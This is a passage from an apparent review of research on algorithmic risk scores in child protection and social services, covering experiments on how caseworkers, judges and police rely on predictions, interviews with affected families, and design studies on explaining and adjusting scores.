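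The experiment that most closely resembles the use of a child protection score is in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024). Trail recruited 251 American lawyers, judges and law students with experience of child welfare or juvenile law, and asked them to answer as if they were the judge. They read about two boys, aged 10 and 5, whose cases he adapted from real disputes in Texas. They rated on a six-point scale whether the state should remove each boy from home. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high score from an invented model based on the Allegheny tool, and answered the same questions again.

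High scores changed people's answers about both boys. Medium and low scores also had significant effects, but less consistently. These results seem to conflict with the recorded meetings in Douglas County, where teams also decided before seeing the score but rarely changed their minds afterwards.

Part of the difference may come from how change was measured. On a six-point scale, a participant who moves from "probably not" to a slightly less firm answer counts as having changed, while a Douglas team could only choose whether to investigate. The second round of questions also began by reminding participants of the new score, which may have made them think they ought to use it. Trail also told participants that the algorithm was 90 percent accurate, to increase their confidence in it. That figure means little for a rare event, because if one child in ten is removed, a model that predicts "no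 removal" for every child is also 90 percent accurate.

Courts do not currently use these scores, and Trail's result is a reason to be cautious about introducing them. Judges, unlike hotline staff, decide whether to remove a child. If a high score made a judge more likely to do so, it would help cause the removal it predicted, which would make the model look more accurate.

### Caseworkers given right and wrong answers

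In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested working caseworkers on benefit rules rather than risk. They recruited 125 people from Los Angeles charities who help clients apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies and what income counts. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a suggested answer to each question that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and set how many were wrong, so their accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

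The control group got 49 percent of the questions right. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent) got 57 percent right, and those with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent. Even mediocre advice therefore helped on average, but wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The researchers compared answers on the 35 questions for which at least some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

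| Questions | Right without advice | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice | Accuracy at which advice breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other three. If N, C and W are the shares right with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice, then advice helps on average only if its accuracy exceeds

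(N − W) / (C − W)

Caseworkers did poorly on the hard questions by themselves, so even a poor chatbot would help them there, but on easy questions they would do better alone unless the chatbot was right more than 80% of the time. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers sorted the questions by how well the control group happened to do on them, and only four were easy. Still, it supports the Allegheny workers who said they used the score mainly when they were unsure.

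The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought a chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04. With 94 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.24, so it is weak at best. They said they followed about 70 percent of the suggestions, and they did not agree more often with the more accurate chatbots.

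Of the characteristics the researchers examined, a high opinion of the chatbot best predicted a caseworker's accuracy. But even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than the average caseworker working alone, so caseworkers who followed it more often tended to do better, whether or not they had good reason to trust it. The same trust in a tool less accurate than they were would have lowered their accuracy.

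Gosciak and colleagues also describe an "AI underreliance plateau", in which improving the chatbot's accuracy beyond about 80 percent helped caseworkers less and less. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 percent correctly. The researchers attribute this to a lack of trust, but inattention may also have played a part, since 37 percent of participants failed a demanding attention check. "Underreliance" here means doing worse than caseworkers could have if they had known how accurate the chatbot was. They did not know, so sticking to an answer they felt sure of was not necessarily unreasonable.

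Caseworkers in the experiment were asked not to look anything up. At work, they could check a policy manual or ask a colleague, and would probably catch some of the wrong answers. Allegheny's screeners could open a family's records, which may be why they noticed many scores that were too low. But an expert can verify the answer to a benefits question the same day. Screeners can't check a two-year forecast that quickly, so they may find it even harder to learn when to trust their tool.

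### Advice that fits what officials already think

In the Netherlands, the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human. Participants judged teachers' performance after reading about them and seeing a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

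A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine again made no significant difference. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither special deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in the policing of childcare benefits, which may have made officials more cautious.

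The same tendency in child protection would lead workers to accept high scores more readily for families they already suspected. The experiments make this plausible but don't estimate how often it happens. Allegheny's records show little sign of selective acceptance by race, although they can't rule it out. The comparison with a human expert also differs from hotline work, where screeners don't choose between a score and an expert's forecast. A screener may feel obliged to follow her managers' expectations about the score more than the score itself.

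Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, studied professional judgement instead of stereotypes. They presented each of 124 Dutch police officers with up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the offenders, and a mock AI system recommended one. Interviews with other officers had established which place most police would favour. For the cash machine robbery, this was the one near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the favoured place and whether it gave a reason.

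Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The four groups gave these averages:

| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The place police would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues found that trust was 0.38 points higher when the advice matched professional opinion (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.62), about a third of a standard deviation. Officers still rated the unexpected advice above the middle of the scale on average, so the researchers overstate their result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

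The effect on decisions may have been even smaller. Each extra point of trust was associated with 28 percent higher odds of choosing the recommended place, with an interval from almost no increase to about 60 percent. An increase of 0.38 points would raise the odds by about 10 percent. If officers would otherwise follow the advice 60 times in 100, they would follow it about 62 times with the extra trust. Whether the advice agreed with officers' own judgement could also affect their choices without changing their trust ratings, but none of the study's three hypotheses tested this.

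The analysis also does not measure reliance. The researchers included a group that received no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their registered hypotheses.

Selten and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, and Eiermann and colleagues observed teams in Douglas County accepting scores that matched their own view. But some extra doubt about surprising advice is reasonable. If robbers usually take the highway, a system that sends police elsewhere is more likely to be wrong. The experiment can't show whether the officers were biased, because that depends on how often the unexpected advice was right, and the invented crimes had no right answer.

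### Explanations: trust, reliance and accuracy

In the same experiment, explanations raised officers' trust by an estimated 0.13 points (interval −0.13 to 0.40). The study found no clear effect, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Any benefit seems to have been limited to unexpected advice, where average trust rose by 0.25 points, although the difference between the two kinds of advice could easily be due to chance.

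Officers may also have learned little from the explanations. One explanation was that the system had chosen a place "because suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", the same reason officers in the interviews had given. The explanations covered single recommendations, not how the system worked in general, so the experiment did not test the kind of explanation that could help a worker avoid double-counting.

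Members of the public responded differently. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 participants. Explanations of any kind increased people's trust in the recommendations and their trust-related behaviour.

The two results may not conflict, since the interval for the police officers includes a modest increase. If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the participants differed. Police officers can compare a recommendation with years of experience that most citizens don't have. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may simply appreciate the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation says. If so, an explanation could raise trust in a bad recommendation as much as in a good one.

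More trust is therefore not enough to show that an explanation works. In a yes-or-no decision, let a be the share of advice that is right. The worker's accuracy is then

accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose a worker follows 60 percent of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and an explanation persuades her to follow 70 percent. If the advice is right 80 percent of the time, her accuracy rises from 56 to 62 percent. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, her accuracy falls from 48 to 46 percent. Her trust and reliance grow by the same amount in both cases, but she is no better at recognising mistakes. A good explanation would make her follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

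Experiments that measure only trust can't show whether explanations improve decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) measured both, using a predictive policing system. Retired police officers and lay people saw explanations in text, pictures or both. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. None of the versions helped either group trust the system only as much as it deserved.

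Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice. An explanation can also make a sound score look wrong. MIT News gives the example of a child whose three past referrals lower the score, because the average child in the database has more. A screener who sees this may decide that the model is broken.

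Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, propose that the effect of explanations depends on the person, the task and the organisation. Their model fits the mixed results, but the paper does not test it. For a hotline, the biggest gap in the evidence is long-term use. A participant in an experiment sees a few explanations in one sitting, while a screener would see thousands over the years. She might gradually learn what the score includes, or stop reading the explanations.

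### When a supervisor can see the prediction

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows what vignettes can miss. It covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers at employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. Caseworkers first recorded their own estimate of how long each person would be out of work. The software then showed them an algorithm's prediction for a random half of the cases. The canton hoped caseworkers would give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

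The caseworkers revised their estimates in response to the predictions, but they then put more effort into people whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly. They were more likely to arrange a second meeting with these job seekers within a month, and these job seekers left unemployment sooner. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment. In the half of cases without predictions, caseworkers did not favour people they thought would find work quickly, so this was not just an existing habit of concentrating on easy cases.

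Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves from blame. Their supervisors monitor how long people stay unemployed and discuss individual cases. If someone with poor prospects stays out of work, the caseworker can point to how hard the case was. That excuse is weaker once the algorithm has predicted an early return to work. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not vary supervision, but it fits the pattern well.

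If a vignette had asked these caseworkers to estimate how long someone would be unemployed, the results would have shown that they used the predictions sensibly, but not that their extra effort went to the wrong people. At a child protection hotline, the risk of blame probably makes supervisors more likely to investigate. If a supervisor closes a referral with a score of 20 and the child is later hurt, the score is a record that she was warned. She may therefore send an investigator to a family she would have left alone if she were answering an anonymous survey.

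## Interviews with families and communities: where their distrust comes from

The family that gets this extra visit will probably never learn that a score played a part in it. Allegheny County does not tell parents their scores, and family courts seal their records. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) could not identify a single family whom the tool had marked for a mandatory investigation. Much of the fieldwork on risk scores also left families out, as Saxena and Guha acknowledge of their own study. Researchers who did interview families mostly asked about predictive tools in general, so their interviews can explain why people distrust the tools but cannot show whether a particular score harmed anyone.

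### Distrust of the agency

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops in the United States in 2018 with 83 people, including families involved with child protection, agency employees and service providers. Toi Āria, a New Zealand design group, helped run the workshops. Participants discussed scenarios about specific choices in designing a tool. The researchers included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the Allegheny tool.

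According to a 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues, participants saw the algorithms as black boxes that lacked context and learned from biased data. They thought the tools judged families by their deficits, and they worried about the effect on workers' decisions. But Brown and colleagues concluded that much of this discomfort came from a general distrust of the existing system. They recommended more transparency and better communication.

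One scenario shows how distrust of an agency can spread to its statistics. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that participants approved of offering a young mother support such as home visits. When the offer mentioned that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, participants took it as a threat. They found a 4 in 5 chance more threatening and wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

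When a child protection agency tells a family the risk that their child will be removed, the prediction can sound like a threat, because the agency may itself ask a court to order the removal. A doctor who tells a patient that he has a 1 in 5 chance of a stroke doesn't raise this problem, because the doctor won't cause the stroke. Better wording can't entirely fix the problem as long as the score predicts removal.

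Chouldechova cites an estimate that 37 percent of American children experience a child welfare investigation by the age of 18. According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, more than half of Black children do, and more than one in ten enter foster care.

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use predictive models at all. Chouldechova worked on this study too. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with experience of child protection, and 20 had worked for an agency or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Two workshops were for parents only, so that they could speak without staff present. The researchers spent ten minutes explaining how the models work, led an hour's discussion and then asked for ideas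 to change the models or the system.

One mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child. A caseworker pointed out that a mother on welfare in California might receive $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in the caseworker's county received at least $1,000. People with these experiences did not necessarily see a more efficient agency as an improvement.

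Of 32 survey respondents, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. At least seven people therefore distrusted the agencies without rejecting the models. Among the participants, one parent wanted to reform the agencies and abolish the models, while two agency staff wanted to abolish the agencies but thought there was "a place for the tools".

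Distrust of an agency also affects how people interpret its records. One participant, who had been in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six past cases meant the child welfare agency had failed to help a family six times. A predictive model counts those cases as signs of risk in the family. The cases may reflect both the agency's failures and the family's risk, and it isn't possible to tell from the records alone how much they reflect each.

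Stapleton and colleagues found that participants' opinions did not change significantly during the workshops, even though they learned how the models work. A survey this small would miss a modest change, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that transparency would do much to change the minds of people who object to how agencies use the scores. When one administrator suggested saying "high need" instead of "high risk", others replied that they would be uncomfortable with any label from a model.

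The survey also can't show how common these opinions are. Nineteen of 32 is 59 percent, and even for a random sample the 95 percent interval would be wide:

0.59 ± 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 32), or about 42 to 76 percent

The sample was not random because the researchers recruited through professional contacts and an organisation for affected parents, whose members may have stronger complaints than a parent who had one brief visit from an investigator. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem. Small workshops can still uncover objections and the reasons for them, which an agency can then check. If one parent finds a false entry in her file, the agency has an error to correct, even if she is not a typical parent.

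### Records that families dispute

Edwards, Gillies and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Pre-problem families* that distrust does not come only from bad experiences with an agency. They held nine focus groups with 36 British parents, most of whom had used only everyday services open to all families. They also interviewed 23 parents with experience of family services, ranging from help with parenting to the temporary removal of their children. Parents in both the focus groups and the interviews argued that "the past is not predictive".

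Across groups of families, scores built from past records do predict removals. But the parents were mostly objecting to the idea that a family's past determines its future, which even the highest score does not show. One mother, who had a lot of contact with social services in her youth, said they "treat you as the person that you were when they first met you".

The researchers asked parents about scanning records on all families to find those that might develop problems later, which is a more intrusive use of data than a hotline score. Parents generally accepted stepping in when there were signs of a current problem. A hotline runs its tool only after somebody has reported a concern, so the parents' objection applies most strongly to a referral with a trivial allegation and a high score.

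Several parents described false or prejudiced entries in their files, and Black parents were especially worried about them. One mother challenged an untrue entry about her child that she attributed to stereotyping. Staff told her they could add a correction but could not delete the original. A caseworker who opens the file can read both, but a model that only counts entries would still count the false one. Edwards and colleagues recommend giving parents a right to see their records online and a fast way to correct them. They also recommend regular independent reviews of the models' accuracy.

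Distrust can distort the data used to score people. A formerly homeless man told Kuo and colleagues that he had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times. He thought they were judging him by his record. The housing tool in his county counts hospital use as a sign of need, so avoiding hospitals can lower a person's score.

In child protection, distrust can raise a family's risk score. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites research that found that some tools use a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. A parent who is afraid of the agency may seem uncooperative, and the higher score would give the agency another reason to watch her.

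Fear may also keep parents from seeking help. A British mother described online forums where parents warn each other, "Don't ask for help because it will be used against you". Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's Department of Human Services, told the Associated Press she worried that telling parents their scores could discourage them from using services, so the county keeps the scores secret. But a lawyer for parents in the county said clients already ask whether the system is watching them because they used public assistance.

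### Where families and workers agree

Families and frontline workers both complain that scores leave out the circumstances behind a record. One participant in the housing study had first become homeless as a former foster child with no family to support her. She was now an adult who could not work because of her health, and she had tried to phone the county to update her information but could not reach anyone. A service provider thought a young woman newly on the street would get a very low score, even though she could be in more danger than someone who had survived there for years. Allegheny screeners used the same kind of facts, such as a father being in jail, to override scores.

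The two groups also agree that the tools treat the use of public services as a sign of risk. An Allegheny worker told GroupLens, "if you're poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher". A mother in the American workshops described going on welfare after a partner left: "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." Allegheny County no longer uses welfare benefits in the score, but other records still reflect poverty. British parents pointed out the opposite error: the tools might miss a dentist's or lecturer's family because it did not fit the profile.

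Dalton said Allegheny was considering adding private insurance data to capture more about wealthier families. This could make the comparison between rich and poor families fairer, but it would mean collecting more information about everyone, which would hardly satisfy parents who object mainly to surveillance.

Families and workers also question the prediction target, but for different reasons. Allegheny screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now. In the housing study, participants asked whose interests the target served. A formerly homeless man thought the tool favoured "people that are causing problems for others in society" over people who suffer quietly. A service provider noted that psychiatric stays and the other events the tool predicts cost public agencies money. These events can still be reasonable measures of harm, since an emergency visit is often a sign of real suffering,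 but a tool that predicts them might miss someone in great need.

Service users disagreed on some points. Kuo and colleagues met each of their 21 participants separately and showed them anonymous comments from other groups, so homeless people could respond to county workers' opinions without having to face them. A service provider argued that a tool that ignores race cannot be fair, while a homeless participant who identified as African American said race was not "a big deal". An agency that consults only one organisation could easily mistake that organisation's position for the community's.

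### Who should be able to overrule a score

Caseworkers usually see their freedom to override a score as protection for families. Many participants in the American workshops saw it as another way for bias to enter the decision. They doubted that models would remove individual prejudice as long as caseworkers could override them. One participant, a doctoral student who studied public algorithms, asked whether a caseworker's override might be "a form of bias in itself". But several participants also opposed letting a model decide alone.

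These positions are easier to reconcile if it matters whether an override starts or stops an investigation. A parent who trusts neither the worker nor the score has reason to want either one to be able to stop an investigation, but neither to be able to start one alone. An agency could adopt this rule and investigate only when the worker favors it and the score is high. It would visit fewer families needlessly but miss more children in danger. Allegheny's procedures instead make it easier to investigate a low-risk referral than to close a high-risk one.

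The software fault in Allegheny gives some support to families' fear that a score will sway the worker, since staff often followed the high-risk default even when it appeared by mistake. Workers in the workshops also expected pressure to follow a model. One imagined that if a child died after staff had disagreed with it, people would say the tool had shown staff what the family needed.

The evidence is weaker for the fear that scores lead to more investigations overall. Scores made little difference to how many families staff investigated in Allegheny or in the large Colorado trial, though they can still change which families staff investigate.

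People seeking housing had more reason to welcome a worker's discretion, because it could get them a home. Some wanted more human involvement in the county's scoring, and a service provider wanted workers to have extensive training in when to overrule it. But homeless participants feared that the county would rely on the tool to avoid the slower work of finding out what a person needs. Not all of them thought the old questionnaire was fairer, and one said they got in by being "a really good test taker."

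### The case for refusing prediction

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that child protection agencies should not use predictive risk models at all. Their participants suggested other ways to deal with the problems that lead agencies to buy them. Agencies could reduce caseloads, train staff better, have diverse teams make decisions, and give families the money they would spend on the models. Allegheny County has paid its tool's developers more than $1 million.

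Others wanted to use data to evaluate the agencies' workers, foster homes and services instead of the parents. Two participants proposed a tool for teachers and other professionals who must by law report suspected abuse. It would advise them when not to make a report and where else a family could get help. With such a tool, the school counsellor in the invented case might have found the mother evening childcare without calling the hotline.

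Some participants would accept a model that directed help to families. Allegheny already has one, Hello Baby, which identifies parents of newborns who might benefit from support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) argues that this is a safer use of prediction because families can decline the offer and a mistake does them little harm, so even a moderately accurate model can be useful. But the participants who welcomed home visits opposed any mention of a statistical tool. Others feared that preventive services would bring more families to the agency's attention.

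In New York City, support and monitoring can be hard to separate. The city's agency uses risk scores to decide how closely to monitor families during investigations, according to the Social Science Research Council. For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents affected by one of the city's models, each at least three times, for a total of 39 interviews. The parents said they felt the model's effects in the services they had to accept and in how caseworkers treated them. Several also said that the agency's flag had raised their priority for public housing. The interviews are detailed, but the parents could not see the scores, and there was no similar group of parents with low scores for comparison. This makes it hard to tell the model's influence from that of a strict caseworker.

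Agencies have a strong reply to the case for refusal: someone still has to decide which families to investigate. Dalton said workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", and described the score as a check on their personal biases. People who distrust caseworkers have some reason to accept this argument. One workshop participant, who licensed services for a human services department, wanted larger reforms but thought a model with the right data could reduce subjective bias "in the meantime". An executive order from President Trump also encourages wider use, urging states to adopt technology such as predictive analytics, according to StateScoop.

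The Colorado trial gives this reply some support, because children whose teams could see a score had fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the result is uncertain. None of the workshops compared a predictive model with smaller caseloads or cash for families, so they can't show that either alternative would protect children better. An agency could also combine a model with either one.

Parents' interests can differ from their children's, and few participants in these studies could speak from a child's experience. The American workshops included one former foster youth and one adoptee, and excluded anyone under 18. Someone whose case the hotline wrongly closed when they were a child might want it to investigate more often. But not everyone who grew up in foster care sides with the agencies. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who became a therapist and placement specialist in Allegheny,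 told the Associated Press that even a perfect tool would not help because it draws on "very imperfect data systems".

Families who would accept some tools still want a say in their design. Service providers in the housing study recalled discussing possible changes to the county's old questionnaire at least once a year, but those discussions stopped after a few information sessions about the new tool. A county worker doubted that clients could give useful feedback on an algorithm. But after the researchers used comic strips to explain the tool's design, people who had experienced homelessness questioned what it predicted, how old its records were and whom it left out.

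## Design studies: explanations, added context, training and feedback

Child protection workers, like the housing applicants who saw the comic strips, made many suggestions when researchers showed them how a tool might be different. During the July 2021 visits to Allegheny's hotline, researchers discussed ten possible changes with 12 screeners and supervisors. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes their reactions to each. The interviews took place during shifts, so not everyone discussed every idea. The researchers used sketches and questions instead of working software.

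Such interviews can show why workers want a change, but not whether it would improve their decisions. Some of the main proposals have had stronger tests than others:

| Proposed change | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Explaining what raised or lowered a score | Mock referrals, with child protection staff |
| Letting workers correct the inputs | Sketches only |
| Prompts about facts the model lacks | An online experiment |
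| Practice on example cases | An online experiment with novices |
| Judging before seeing the score | Real referrals in Douglas County, and an experiment with veterinary radiologists |
| A different prediction target | Real referrals in Allegheny, where the county dropped one of its two targets |
| Feedback on past decisions | Sketches only |

The two changes that reached real referrals came without a comparison group, so their effect on decisions is unclear.

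### Explaining a score

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed explanations for staff in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a tool like Douglas County's. One of the researchers, Vaithianathan, had developed the tool. The researchers first spent two days watching staff screen referrals without it. In a later practice session, they watched three teams use scores to decide seven to nine past referrals each. One team looked at a family's history again because the score was so high. Another said they were surprised by how low a score was but had not reconsidered because of it, and that they wished they knew "how we got to the score".

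The researchers then designed five screens and showed them to staff. They tested four of the screens with 13 workers, who analysed mock referrals and said which screens had helped:

| What the screen showed | Share of 73 analyses in which staff found it helpful |
|---|---|
| How much each fact raised or lowered this child's score | 92% |
| Past children with a given score: their records and how many were removed | 21% |
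| How the score would change if some facts were different | 16% |
| Which facts matter most to the model in general | 0% |
| What happened to earlier children with similar records | Dropped before the test |

The most popular screen used a method called SHAP, which divides the gap between a child's prediction and the average prediction among the facts in the record. For a regression like the Colorado model, if one treats the facts as unrelated, each fact's share is

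contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

measured in log-odds. Suppose each past referral has a weight of 0.2 and the average child in the data has four. A child with two past referrals gets a contribution of 0.2 × (2 − 4) = −0.4. The screen would therefore list the two referrals as a "protective factor", a term the researchers borrowed from the staff's own vocabulary.

To a social worker, a protective factor is something that keeps a child safe, such as a trusted grandmother. Two past referrals are fewer than average, but they don't protect a child. One participant objected to a screen that counted two parents' missing birth dates as protective. A missing date might lower a score because the agency could not match the parent to other records, which would not mean the child was safer. A worker who takes the software's "protective" label literally could close a referral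 for a bad reason.

Other problems were easier to fix. The model had more than 400 inputs, and staff wanted to see only the important ones, so the revised screen showed ten. It also merged overlapping items, such as a child's age in years and a separate entry for each age group. Entries marked "false" were replaced with plain statements such as "child does not have siblings".

Staff in Allegheny also welcomed explanations. Six of the eight who considered a list of the information the tool had and had not used thought it would help. One supervisor expected to feel more confident overriding a score if the main factors behind it were irrelevant to the case. Six of seven saw some value in a screen that, when their own assessment differed sharply from the score, pointed out facts they might have overlooked.

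All seven said the screen's value would depend on how detailed it was. One screener, shown an example stating that this was a mother's fourth referral, asked, "What is in the report?" Four calls from a feuding neighbour are weaker evidence than four from a paediatrician. If an explanation only counts referrals, the worker can see what affected the score but still has to open the file to learn whether the referrals are worrying.

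Another screener wanted to see only unusual influences on the score, because staff have already read the family's records by the time they run the tool. ILIV-SHAP, a method Guo and colleagues presented in 2026, may suit this request. It highlights the information in a model's output that adds to what the person already knows. For a hotline screener, it could leave out the three referrals she has just read about and point to a record she missed.

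### Whether explanations cause overreliance

The main objection to explanations is that they may persuade workers to accept a bad score, as some of the general experiments found. The Larimer test gives some reason for concern about inexperienced staff. The researchers also gave mock referrals to 12 data and social scientists who had never screened a case. They reported relying heavily on the score in 46 percent of their analyses, compared with 16 percent for the child protection staff. One used the score to justify closing a referral "without exploring in detail all the factors".

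That comparison shows a difference between novices and staff, but not an effect of the explanations, because both groups had them. Zytek and colleagues also did not measure whether participants made good decisions. The callers' stories were real, but software had generated the accompanying family records, so the cases had no true outcome to compare decisions with. One participant noticed that the records and the story did not match.

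Trust also did not reliably show whether the explanations worked. Of the 41 classifiable reasons workers gave for trusting a score, the most common, given 10 times, was that it agreed with their own view. Douglas County's teams had the same habit, and a list of ten facts could make it worse by giving a team material to defend a score it likes or dismiss one it doesn't.

A screen that listed "past referrals: 0" next to a thick file might have exposed Allegheny's software fault at once. An agency could test whether explanations help staff catch such errors by giving them mock referrals, some with deliberately faulty records, and explaining the scores to only half the staff. The explanations would be worth adding if staff who received them caught more of the faulty scores without rejecting more of the correct ones.

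Time is another constraint. The Larimer teams spent five to ten minutes on a referral and discussed the decision only in the last one or two. Staff thought the general screens about the model contained too much to read in that time and would be more useful in training. They also thought supervisors could use the "what if" screen to review decisions later, but worried that someone deciding a live case would read it as advice. For example, changing "four referrals" to "one" on the screen lowers the score, but a family can't undo past referrals.

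### Uncertainty and similar cases

Researchers often suggest showing how uncertain a prediction is, so that people know when to rely on it. Allegheny workers had mixed feelings about a sketch with a probability curve drawn over the score. Some thought a wide curve would make them read the file more closely. Others would have ignored the width and used the peak, and one screener said the curve would "just make me even more confused". Another misread the lower end of the curve as meaning that earlier reports had been unfounded.

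Participants preferred a warning that a case was unusual, with the reasons. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health diagnoses who had been treated in another county. Allegheny's tool had no record of the treatment and gave a low score, but staff investigated anyway. A worker who saw a note about missing records would know where to look, while one who saw only a curve would just know to be careful. A supervisor was unimpressed by the sketch's example, a referral that named no perpetrator, because she would notice the missing name herself.

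Workers disagreed most about seeing similar past cases. Six of nine in Allegheny thought it would be at least somewhat useful, and one liked the idea of having facts and trends to support a recommendation. A supervisor said, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Larimer staff thought a screen showing such cases could lead to biased or self-fulfilling decisions, so the researchers left it out of their test.

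The supervisor's objection to comparing families also applies to the score itself, since any statistical prediction rests on what happened to other families. A more limited objection applies to the sketch, which showed the three most similar cases. If 35 percent of children like this one are later removed, three such cases will include no removals 27 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). A worker who sees three children safely at home may find them far more persuasive than a percentage based on thousands of cases, even though they are much weaker evidence.

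### Correcting the inputs

A design sketch let screeners leave a person or a fact out of the tool's calculation and see the new score. All eight workers who discussed it liked the idea. Screeners already did a crude version of this, rerunning the tool without a family member to learn how it worked, but they saw the new design as a way to give the tool contextual knowledge. Agency rules made them include relatives who had died or no longer had any part in the child's life, and they believed that including them distorted the scores.

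Workers could manipulate scores, much as the Wisconsin caseworkers changed their answers to raise foster parents' pay. Two screeners also worried that they did not know enough to adjust scores, or might do so in a biased way. Workers suggested that the supervisor see the original score next to the adjusted one, and that whoever changed it explain why in writing. These safeguards would not prevent bias, but the record would let an agency check whether staff removed absent fathers more readily for some families than for others. The examples workers gave would mostly lower scores, so the agency should also check whether staff ever used the feature to raise one.

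The safeguards leave a statistical problem unsolved. Suppose that 30 percent of children whose father has a jail record are later removed. Half of these fathers live with the child, and the removal rate for their children is 40 percent. The other half live elsewhere, and the rate is 20 percent. For children whose father has no jail record, the rate is 10 percent. The model has no data on where fathers live, so it predicts 30 percent for every child whose father has a jail record. If a screener who knows that the father has moved out deletes him, the prediction falls to 10 percent, although the actual rate for these children is 20 percent.

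Deleting the father overcorrects because the model then scores the child as if the father had never been in jail. The developers could avoid this by adding a field for who lives in the home and refitting the model on cases where staff have filled it in. That would take years of new records, and Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that building and validating an adjustable tool would be a major technical undertaking. Until then, it may be safer for a worker to leave the score alone, adjust her own judgement and record why.

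### Prompts about what the model cannot see

A prompt is a much easier way to bring in context. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, studied prompts about "unobservables", facts that may affect the outcome but that the model lacks. In their online experiment, people made predictions with a model's help, and prompts told them about potentially relevant unobservables.

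The prompts changed how people combined these facts with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effects also depended on how much participants already knew about the subject.

This result counts against the idea that workers mainly need to know what a score leaves out, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule. A Douglas County team can learn from a prompt that the score does not reflect the grandmother who has moved in, so adjusting for her would not count her twice, but they still wouldn't know whether her arrival should cut the odds of removal by a factor of 4 or only by a tenth. Someone who had been ignoring her may now give her too much weight. To improve predictions, a prompt might need to include evidence of how much such facts usually matter, which an agency could gather only by recording those facts.

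Prompts avoid some of the objections to other designs. A general reminder that the tool lacks information about who lives in the home gives workers little they could use to manipulate a score, and it takes seconds to read. But staff may stop reading it over thousands of referrals.

### Practice before the real decisions

Some information may be more useful in training than during a decision. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should first decide what a worker ought to be able to do, then how to measure it, and only then what to show her. The paper sketches two exercises for users of the Allegheny tool. In one, a worker makes decisions on old referrals with the score shown and gets immediate feedback. In the other, she guesses the score from the file and learns how close she was.

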